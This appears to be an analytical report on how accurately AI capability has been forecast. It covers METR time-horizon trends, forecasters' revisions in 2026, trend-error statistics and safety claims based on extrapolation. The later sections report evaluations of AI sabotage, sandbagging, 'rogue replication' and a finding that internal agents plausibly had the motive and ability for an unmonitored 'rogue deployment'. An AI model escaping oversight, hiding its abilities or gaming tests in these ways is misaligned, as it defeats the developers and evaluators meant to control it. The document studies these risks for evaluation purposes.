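The scenario has done much better on one of its central claims, how far AI speeds up AI research, though the group's verdict on it reversed in less than a year. In early 2026 the group judged that this speed-up was also behind the scenario's schedule. It had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025 after a randomized trial by METR found that software developers took longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use AI. But the group calculated from METR's November report on Anthropic that the speed-up was five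 months ahead of the scenario.

The November estimate is uncertain. Benchmark scores at Anthropic had risen 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR could only guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

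### The forecasters' revisions in 2026

The group moved its dates earlier three times that year. The April revision put Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder in mid-2028. The August revision moved the dates only slightly earlier but changed the method. Lifland and colleagues wrote that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now preferred to extend the trend in coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. They assumed that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, so going from 1.5 to 2 takes as long as going from 2 to 3.

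The November revision was far larger. It concerns a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. By November, every author expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and they named METR's report as the largest single reason.

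Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their filtered model gave February 2027. The February date is the weakest because it comes from the few simulated histories that passed the filter, fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's, which lie at the extreme end of a distribution the group had just found to be wrong. When they also required the histories to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later.

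In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that forecast dates should move earlier, but gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a probability under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Zvi thinks forecasters could have made much of this revision months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. Still, the surprise was widespread. Zvi notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

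### Which way the errors ran

Every forecast in this record of SWE-bench Verified scores for 2025 was too high, as was Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for January 2026. Some respondents to the AI 2025 survey argued that reasoning models suit coding tasks, that companies train hard for this benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly on the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled by the overestimates. It doubted that faulty questions had held scores back, because it put the error rate at 5% to 10% and some system had solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI's later audit found faulty tests in about 16% of the benchmark, so faulty tests may explain more of the gap than Epoch AI thought.

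Errors in percentage points are also hard to compare because scores can't exceed 100%. A forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low but up to 88 points too high. In terms of the odds of solving a problem, the survey's 7-point error on SWE-bench was a factor of 1.7, about the same as its 13-point error on OSWorld. Its error on Cybench was a factor of 2.8.

Measures without a ceiling have mostly exceeded forecasts. Revenue is the clearest case, because the survey's respondents were unusually optimistic about AI and still predicted only about half the final figure. On a logarithmic scale, about half the miss came from the survey's outdated baseline. The survey listed revenue of $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year and many respondents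 had extrapolated two- to threefold growth. Cotra also underestimated revenue, forecasting $17 billion, though she was too optimistic on every benchmark except FrontierMath.

Her time-horizon forecast for 2026 failed within weeks. She had given a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She abandoned the forecast because Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks ten months later, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

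The forecasts of OpenAI's valuation and of public concern are among the exceptions to the pattern. The year being forecast may matter as much as the type of measure. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had seen reasonably compelling arguments that 50% time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. He concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before, but a year later METR's report showed that he had expected too small a speed-up for 2026. Most forecasts for 2025 came from people who expected an acceleration that was slow to appear, and several of the forecasts for 2026 were made before that acceleration showed in public data.

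Whether a forecast looks too high or too low can also depend on the outcome measure. Naam compares the same forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's records of real work and finds the forecasts far too high. METR's November update offers some support, because the systems did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. According to Newsroom America, they did worse than people on one of these tasks, scoring philosophical arguments.

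### Do trend lines beat experts?

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a useful test because its members knew METR's data. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. METR's 207-day doubling time, counted from that day, gives 3.5 hours by the end of the year, almost exactly what experts and superforecasters predicted. The 131-day doubling time METR published in January gives 5.8 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed, so the faster rate looks like the better forecast, though the result isn't final.

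The panel was more cautious about later dates. Its median expert expected an eight-hour 80% horizon by 2030 and its median superforecaster expected one by 2028, but even the 207-day trend line reaches eight hours in September 2027. If systems reach eight hours in 2027, extrapolating the trend will have been more accurate than either group's median forecast.

But an analyst has to judge which trend to extrapolate. When Cotra made her forecast, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The trend since 2023 on the same task suite implied about 26, and two weeks later METR's revised suite implied about 45. Cotra started from the long-run trend and raised her estimate because she suspected growth had sped up. Her forecast was more accurate than the long-run trend but less accurate than the trend since 2023, which was already available to her.

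Pimpale and colleagues' statistical method forecast scores of 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench for January 2026. The survey's medians for the end of 2025 were 88% and 62%, so the two sets of forecasts had nearly the same errors. Survey respondents did better on RE-Bench, where the method forecast that a score of 1.0 would not be reached until December 2026, although it assumed simpler tools. Across the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the survey's medians missed by 10 points on average. That compares well with the best method's 8-point error in a backtest, which covered much shorter periods.

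The written explanations suggest why people sometimes do worse. Epoch AI read those of a few dozen respondents and found two likely causes of the Cybench miss. Some hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. It compared people's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. The people did better, though by a smaller margin on the 56 questions about AI, and Laplace's rule is easier to beat than a fitted trend.

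Neither approach predicted METR's November result. A straight line assumes no acceleration, so the AI Futures Project, which gave acceleration a small probability, was closer to the truth. In 2021 nobody could have fitted a useful line to MATH, because only two models had scores. The evidence favours starting from a recent trend where one exists and distrusting large downward adjustments to it, but it doesn't show that trend lines beat experts in general.

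### Selection and shared data

People remember bold forecasts that came true. They could also have cited *AI 2027* as a failure in early 2026 because of SWE-bench, and as a success in November because of METR's report. Only a complete list of a forecaster's predictions prevents such selective citation, and few forecasters keep one. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Even this record is hard to interpret because the forecasters didn't attach probabilities to their predictions, and a 48% success rate is poor for safe predictions but excellent for daring ones.

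Cotra forecast whether AI would do ten tasks in 2026, giving five easier ones about an 80% chance each and five harder ones about 20%. When she scored the forecasts in August, AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving every problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third. Among the harder tasks, only writing a publishable mathematics paper was in dispute. That count was consistent with her probabilities, with months of the year left, but she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She also warned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

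The way a survey recruits respondents can also bias it. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Yet those respondents forecast the 2025 benchmarks about as accurately as the ones who expected it later.

The record also contains fewer independent tests than forecasts. Cotra, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project all forecast METR's time horizons, and the November surprise also came from METR. If METR's long tasks overstate what systems can do, all the time-horizon forecasts will look too low. Some of the forecasters also have ties to METR. Cotra now works there, and Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, contributed to METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Revenue figures come from the companies'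 sales rather than METR's tasks, so the large miss on revenue is better independent evidence of forecasters' caution than another missed time horizon would be.

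## How much confidence a good record earns in a forecast date

A forecasting model's past errors help show how wide a range its next forecast needs. Most records of AI capability are too short to show how errors grow over five or ten years, but researchers have used the longer histories of other technologies to work out how fast a trend forecast should lose accuracy.

### From past errors to a range

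Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend forecasts on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They assumed that the logarithm of each technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so after an unusually large fall in cost, the forecaster starts from the new cost and doesn't expect it to return to the old trend line.

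The forecaster estimates the drift as the average yearly change over the last m years and extends it t years ahead. There are two sources of error. New shocks add up after the forecast date, and their variance grows in proportion to t. The estimated drift is also a little wrong, and the forecaster repeats that mistake for every year of the forecast, so its variance grows with t². If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, then:

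error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

The table shows the part in brackets for a record of five years and for one of 33 years, the length of the solar-panel record.

| Years ahead | From new shocks | From the estimated drift, m = 5 | Total, m = 5 | Total, m = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 13 |

The typical error is the square root of the variance, so with five years of data a ten-year forecast has five times the typical error of a one-year forecast. When the forecast horizon is longer than the record, most of the error variance comes from error in estimating the drift.

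This simple version is too optimistic, and Farmer and Lafond corrected it in two ways. The forecaster has to estimate K from the same few years as the drift, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated K, by (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3). For m = 5, that doubles it. Shocks also tend to persist, so a good year is more likely to come after another good year. They described this with a parameter θ, which changes the factor in the table from A = t + t²/m to:

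(m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1) ÷ m + θ²) × A − 2θ] ÷ (1 + θ²)

With Farmer and Lafond's value of 0.63 for θ, the factors for m = 5 become about 2, 33 and 100. These are rough because the formula is a poor approximation for such short records, and they used simulations instead.

The model was tested by forecasting each technology's cost from every possible starting year, using only the previous five yearly changes. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the model predicted, and using more data, up to 16 years, made them smaller. Without the correction for persistent shocks, the predicted squared errors were only about half as large as the real ones. The errors include those from breaks in the trends, which were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

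Two features of the test make the method look somewhat better than it would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the observed errors, while estimates from the individual cost histories averaged about 0.25. They also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because their costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole record. A forecaster halfway through that record couldn't have known which trends would fail.

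### From 12 hours to a work-month

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a system will reach a work-month, or 167 hours. The number of doublings needed is:

log₂(167 ÷ 12) = 3.8

Counting from the release of Opus 4.6, this takes about 338 days (until January 2027) at a doubling time of 89 days, the figure in METR's data for systems since 2024. It takes about 498 days (until June 2027) at the 131-day doubling time for systems since 2023, and about 786 days (until April 2028) at the 207-day doubling time for systems since 2019.

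Each of these assumes that the chosen rate is exactly right and that no shocks occur. To put a range around the middle date, the forecaster needs a value for K, but METR's series from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 covers only three years. With m = 3, the correction for estimating K divides by zero, so the expected squared error is infinite. Quarterly changes would give more data points, but growth at this rate is only about 0.7 doublings a quarter, less than METR's measurement error.

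The forecaster can instead estimate K from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger yearly shocks, and fitted two curves to this relationship. For a doubling time of 131 days, the curve fitted on a logarithmic scale gives a K of about 1.2 doublings a year. With that K, the basic formula gives a typical error of 1.65 doublings after 498 days, and an 80% range for the date of roughly 300 to 920 days. That error is plausible, since Malo and colleagues' trend missed by about 1.85 doublings over a similar period.

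But their other curve, a straight line, gives a K of about 2.1, which stretches the 80% range from seven months to nearly five years. Applying either curve to time horizons extrapolates well beyond its data, because the fastest-improving technology in the study, DNA sequencing, improved less than half as fast as time horizons have. The forecaster can therefore defend a range of at least a year and a half, but has little basis for saying how much wider it should be.

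### Doubt about the threshold

The calculation also assumes that a work-month is the relevant horizon. Someone forecasting when AI will replace programmers has to decide what horizon that would require, and backtesting the trend doesn't help with that decision. A tenfold change in the required horizon adds or removes 3.3 doublings.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 12 hours | Days at 89 per doubling | Days at 131 | Days at 207 |
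|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7 hours | 0.5 | 42 | 62 | 99 |
| 167 hours | 3.8 | 338 | 498 | 786 |
| 1,670 hours | 7.1 | 634 | 933 | 1,474 |

Moving from the fastest rate to the slowest delays the forecast date for reaching one work-month by 448 days. Raising the requirement from one work-month to ten, at the middle rate, delays the date by 435 days. Uncertainty about the requirement therefore matters about as much as uncertainty about the rate, and forecasters often disagree about the requirement by more than a factor of ten. For example, Lifland's and Jurkovic's requirements for *AI 2027* differed by a factor of 80.

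The required success rate has a similar effect. Because 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% on month-long tasks adds 2 to 2.6 doublings, or nine to eleven months at the middle rate.

A forecaster can use these figures to estimate how much a good record can narrow a forecast. Suppose the forecaster is 80% sure that the required horizon is within a factor of ten of 167 hours, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.6 doublings. Combining this with the 1.65 doublings of trend error gives a total standard deviation of about 3.1 doublings. A perfect trend forecast would remove only the trend error, reducing the total by about 16%. The forecaster would learn more about the date by finding out what the job requires.

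Differences caused by definitions can be larger still. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the policy research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date in that survey was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. A forecaster with an excellent record on benchmark scores could still be 69 years out if the reader had a different definition in mind.

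### When two models pass the same test

Suppose the threshold is settled and two models have both predicted past gains well. How much more should anyone trust one of them than the other? By Bayes' rule:

new odds of A over B = old odds × (probability A gave the result ÷ probability B gave it)

If two models both assigned the observed result a 30% probability, their likelihood ratio is one and the result doesn't change the odds between them. It does raise the odds of each tenfold against a third model that assigned the result only 3%. Such ties are common in technology forecasting, where quite different explanations of progress often lead to the same forecasts.

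*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six growth laws on 62 technologies. In the paper's general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. In Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Goddard's law uses annual production instead of cumulative production. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year delay and two combinations of the simpler laws.

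"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" fitted each law to the data before a cutoff and scored its later forecasts. Wright's law did best, and Moore's was close behind. One law, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on new data that the paper left it out of the final comparison. Among the other five, differences in error between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws.

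Moore's and Wright's laws performed alike because cumulative production of most of the technologies grew roughly exponentially. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by 20% every two years. A forecaster can't tell from the cost record whether the decline depends on time or on production.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth changes pace. If production starts to double only every four years, Wright's law implies that after eight years the cost will be 64% of its starting level, while Moore's law still implies 41%. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) showed mathematically in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the two laws have the same expected forecast error when production grows at a constant rate. Their formula also shows that Wright's law, if true, gives more accurate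 forecasts when past production growth has been uneven, because uneven growth makes production's effect on cost easier to measure. In their data on 51 products, production had mostly grown too smoothly for this to help.

While training computation grows steadily, a model of AI progress fitted to release dates and one driven by computation can retrodict the same gains. Their forecasts diverge only if growth in spending slows or speeds up. A government considering a limit on computation would need to know which model to use in that case, but a good record up to then would be no reason to prefer either.

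### How many tests a record contains

A model's record can also look stronger than it is because many of its successes come from the same trend. Under Farmer and Lafond's method, a technology with 20 years of cost data yields 105 forecasts, each fitted to five yearly changes. Most of those forecasts share data, and a single shock can make dozens of them inaccurate. Farmer and Lafond therefore compared their results with thousands of simulated datasets that had the same overlaps. They also had 53 technologies to pool.

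A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much overlap matters. If n forecast errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is about as informative as that of this many independent errors:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eight errors with a correlation of 0.8 carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Malo and colleagues' eight later systems, which all beat a single fitted line, may be close to this case. The 0.8 is a guess, but even at 0.5 the eight would count as fewer than two independent errors.

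METR's series since 2019 can be summarised as a long period of fairly steady growth followed by a faster one. If a model forecasts a dozen systems correctly within one of those periods, that is mainly evidence that it has the right slope for that period. The dozen forecasts together count as perhaps one successful test, or two if the model also predicted the change of pace without using data that showed it.

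Agreement between forecasting methods also adds less confidence than it seems to. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computation have all moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They think this agreement strengthens the evidence because the methods are independent. But they also warn that forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors, and that prediction markets often move quickly after major AI releases. If all three methods are responding to the same release, they don't provide three independent observations of AI progress.

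### Parts of a forecast that the record leaves untested

More past data wouldn't help much if the forecast depends on something that had hardly begun. The main example is the feedback loop from automated research. Two models could both have AI making research 1.1 times as fast in 2025, but one could have the speed-up reach only 2 when AI can write all the code, and the other 10. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 10% speed-up adds about 0.3 doublings over a year, which METR's measurements couldn't reliably detect. Both models would pass a backtest on 2025 and then give very different dates for everything after full coding automation.

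The AI Futures Project derived a speed-up of 1.7 from METR's November 2026 report. Applied to time horizons, that would add about two doublings a year. If the estimate holds up, it counts against models that predicted almost no feedback by then, but it doesn't show how strong the feedback will become. Sarma and colleagues point out that automating more research may not accelerate progress, since the extra effort may be needed just to keep up the current pace.

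Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, and badly for tasks it can't yet do. Forecasters who extrapolate anyway tend to imagine a better version of current AI, and Erdil thinks this makes them underestimate progress.

Several of his examples come from economics. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks for which a programmer could write out the rules, shortly before deep learning made written rules unnecessary for many tasks. Later that decade, economists described AI as a machine for making cheap predictions, before systems that write and draw appeared. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

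Erdil makes the same criticism of a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, that language models could affect. He assumes that automation would be worth the cost for 23% of these, or 4.6% of all tasks, and that costs on those would fall by about 15%. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for better language models of the current kind, but objects that the 20% will grow as AI learns to do new things.

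For tasks beyond current AI, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain, which shows that about 10²⁴ operations of training can be enough with a good enough learning algorithm. The largest training runs had already passed that level, but developers lack the algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding it will take between 10³⁰ operations, an upper estimate of what developers have used so far, and 10⁴⁵, a physical limit on how much computation evolution could have used. He spreads the probability evenly over the 15 orders of magnitude between them. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of these, which gives them a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

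Erdil's argument against extrapolation is stronger than his alternative. Nobody can backtest an even spread of probability over 15 orders of magnitude, and lowering its upper limit from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴⁰ would raise the 20% to 30%. Nearly all his examples are of people who expected too little, but tasks beyond current AI can also take longer than expected, as Angry Birds did in Grace's 2016 survey. Still, his distinction limits what METR's trend can support. A good record on software tasks with checkable answers is some evidence about longer tasks of that kind, but much weaker evidence about choosing research directions or running a company.

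The review by Sarma and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion about forecasters. Language models drafted most of the review, directed by researchers who checked the facts and citations. It notes that no forecast of AGI has come due, so nobody has a record on the question that matters most, and that skill on precise, short-term questions may not carry over to vague, long-term ones. The review also cites an earlier analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

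Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of trends in computing power as high, the continuation of scaling laws as medium and specific dates as low. The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. A date derived from a steady trend in computing power can therefore have the lowest rating even though the trend has the highest.

### How often trends break

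Every extrapolation assumes that the trend won't suddenly jump. To find out how often that assumption fails, AI Impacts looked at 37 technological trends in *Discontinuous progress in history*. It found ten events that each clearly produced more progress at once than another century of the previous trend would have, and five that each produced between ten and a hundred years' worth. Another 48 events departed from the expected path by at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear for the researchers to be confident about them.

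The blog post *a prior for technological discontinuities* quotes AI Impacts as finding at least one large, clear jump in 32% of the trends. The post itself counts 12 "big" jumps among 50 technologies and assumes that only a third of those would qualify as large and clear, which gives a share of 8%. The two estimates differ by a factor of four before anyone applies them to AI.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* offers such frequencies as a baseline for AI, to be adjusted using evidence about AI itself. The 32% is a share of whole histories, so it can't be read as a chance per year. If the average history covered a century, it would correspond to roughly 0.4% a year.

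Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes the threshold very high for a fast-moving trend. At a doubling time of 207 days, ten years of progress is nearly 18 doublings, so a system would have to raise the time horizon about 200,000-fold at once to count as even a moderate jump. The faster growth since 2024 put METR's original trend about nine months behind within its first nine months, yet that speed-up wouldn't appear in these figures. The rarity of historic jumps therefore gives little reason to rely on a date two years away, because a modest change of pace is enough to make it wrong.

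The forecast errors that Farmer and Lafond measured are more useful here because they reflect changes of every size in the pace of progress. This is another reason to base the range on forecast errors from many technologies rather than on how closely a curve fits one of them.

### The case for an explicit model

None of this shows that forecasters would do better without a model. The AI Futures Project defended its *AI 2027* model by arguing that people have to rely on some forecast. That defence applies to other models too, because even an unstated guess assumes a growth rate and a threshold. Sarma and colleagues credit models based on computation with forcing forecasters to state assumptions that others can examine. For example, critics could find the low estimate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's model because she had written it down.

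Expert judgement has a poor record in some of the fields where people have checked it. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. They attribute such errors to shared information, herding and vested interests, and recommend using expert opinion alongside trend forecasts, whose typical errors are known.

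The defence of explicit models is strongest for those that forecast better than a simple alternative. The law that Nagy and colleagues dropped was also explicit, and it forecast worse than simpler laws. Writing down an assumption lets people correct it, but the assumption may still be wrong, and a precise date from a complicated model can persuade people who would have doubted the same date offered as a guess.

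A model's errors can make its forecast dates too late as well as too early, though people often treat doubts about a model only as a reason to expect later dates. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts more than about ten years ahead tended to overestimate progress slightly, while METR's original seven-month doubling time soon proved too long. In the work-month example, raising K from 1.2 to 2.1 doublings a year doesn't change the central date, but it raises the chance of taking more than three years from about 6% to 19% and the chance of taking less than one year from about 23% to 34%.

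## Safety claims that rest on extrapolated capability

AI developers and evaluators also use trends to decide how long they can delay further testing or stronger safeguards. They measure a system's ability, find it below a level they consider dangerous, and estimate how soon the trend could reach that level. If the estimate is at least nine months, for example, they conclude that they can wait nine months. This safety claim relies on extrapolation, so any error in the trend leads to an error in the waiting time.

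With time horizons, the calculation is:

wait = doubling time × log₂(dangerous horizon ÷ current horizon)

### A 40-hour threshold

Suppose an evaluator decides that AI agents become dangerous at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. This threshold is illustrative, since nobody knows which horizon would be dangerous. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on METR's revised suite. Forty hours is 7.5 times as long, or 2.9 doublings.

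| Doubling time | Systems used to estimate it | Wait | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Since 2019 | 602 days | July 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 381 days | December 2026 |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 259 days | August 2026 |

The starting score is also uncertain. METR notes that the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval is 2.3 times its central estimate. From that upper end, 40 hours is 1.7 doublings away, or 153 days at the fastest rate. The published data therefore support estimates of five to 20 months to reach 40 hours.

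An evaluator choosing within that range has to consider the consequences of each kind of error. If safeguards are ready too early, the developer has spent money and staff time sooner than necessary and may have delayed a useful product. If they are ready too late, a dangerous system may already be running inside the company, or thieves may have copied it, and no later safeguard can recover a stolen copy. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports a related point from METR that, if METR had found serious risks in the model, the best time to act would have passed before it received access, because theft and internal use are dangers before release.

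If each day of lateness is k times as bad as each day of earliness, the deadline with the lowest expected loss is the date by which the chance of having crossed the threshold reaches 1 ÷ (k + 1). If lateness is nine times as bad, that is a 10% chance. In the example, assuming a 131-day doubling time and random shocks of 1.2 doublings a year, a size based on other technologies, the chance reaches 10% after about 210 days, so even the fast end of the table, at 259 days, is about seven weeks too late.

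*METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending on computation. That may be right, but an evaluator who extends the wait because of it is relying on a slowdown that hasn't happened yet. The case for the fast end is weaker where mistakes are easy to reverse. If k is one, the evaluator should use the median date.

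In August 2026, after determining that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability, OpenAI required its strictest security for work on them. A significant number of workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to new environments that met this requirement. Preparing those environments sooner would have avoided some of that delay.

The evaluator also has to subtract the time it takes to build the safeguards. Suppose that takes six months and developers have equally capable systems 60 days before they release them. Subtracting both from the 259 days leaves only about 16 days before work on the safeguards has to start.

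### What METR extrapolated in 2025

METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI, METR thought the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to sabotage AI development or hide its abilities strategically, or to be capable of "rogue replication". Rogue replication means obtaining and defending the resources an AI needs to keep running without human help. METR expected these conclusions to hold for later systems after some further development, such as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5.

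That margin was small. The system card lists a horizon of an hour and a half for o3 and two and a quarter hours for GPT-5, a gain of 0.58 doublings, which takes between 52 and 121 days at the three rates in the table. The margin was also circular because METR defined it by the size of the improvement. If the next system had tripled the horizon, the claim wouldn't have been wrong, because it didn't cover improvements that large.

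METR acknowledged the circularity in its next report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and said it would define such margins by calendar time or computing power instead. The new claim covered the six months after November 2025. METR calculated an upper bound in three steps:

1. Resample the time-horizon data many times, each time estimating both the growth rate of OpenAI's models and the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
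2. Extend each growth rate forward, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI already had equally capable systems in internal use.
3. For each future date, take the 97.5th percentile of the results.

The bound for April 2026 was 13 hours and 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR thought most similar methods would give less than 20 hours, and argued that even 20 hours would be too low for rogue replication or a tenfold speed-up of research.

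METR argued that a tenfold speed-up in research would leave researchers only a tenth of the time they used to spend. Reviewing and correcting AI-written code in detail probably takes longer than that in at least some areas, so the AI would have to do almost all the engineering with little supervision. METR doubted that agents could do this if they still failed half of the 20-hour tasks in a clean test. It also noted that agents able to solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

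The next few months provide a partial test of the bound.

| System | Developer | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's upper bound for April 2026 | OpenAI | 13 hours 25 minutes |
| GPT-5.4, on METR's tracker in April 2026 | OpenAI | About 5.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 | Anthropic | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, on the tracker in May 2026 | Anthropic | At least 16 hours |

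Smith reports the figure for GPT-5.4 on the news site gentic.news, counting attempts to game the test as failures. The figure is less than half the bound, so METR's claim about OpenAI held on this measure. The claim did not cover Anthropic's systems, but Opus 4.6 came within 11% of the bound in February, and Mythos Preview passed it. A government that treated the bound as a limit for the whole industry would have been wrong within six months.

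Part of the difference comes from the change of task suite. METR calculated the bound on its original suite, and the revised suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Raising the bound by the same percentages would put it between about 15 and 21 hours, so Mythos Preview may not have exceeded it if both had been measured on the same suite.

It was also hard to measure horizons near the bound with the old suite. METR imagined a composite agent that matched the best result any system had achieved on each task. This agent had a horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours with some possibly faulty tasks removed. A real system could therefore have reached a 20-hour horizon without the test clearly showing it.

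METR's conclusion about automated research has held for longer than the six months it covered. In June 2026, METR (2026) still didn't believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research. But a related danger appeared sooner. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

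This is consistent with the November claim, which concerned agents surviving in the outside world and explicitly excluded sabotage inside AI companies. But it shows that such a claim gives little reassurance about dangers it doesn't cover.

### A cyber trend that kept getting faster

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a self-contained system. It uses an 80% success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

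In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two new systems, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. It leaves open whether they mark a new trend or an isolated jump.

If a safety claim in late 2025 had set a threshold of 128 minutes, three doublings above Sonnet 4.5, models would have been expected to reach it in 24 months at eight months per doubling, or in 14 months under the February estimate. But by May, within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview had solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 had solved five of the six on every attempt. Both models had almost certainly passed 128 minutes.

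AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any single system. When it left out one system at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range measures how sensitive the fitted line is to past data, not how far the next system might fall from the line. An evaluator who used it as the growth range in a safety claim would have set much too small a margin.

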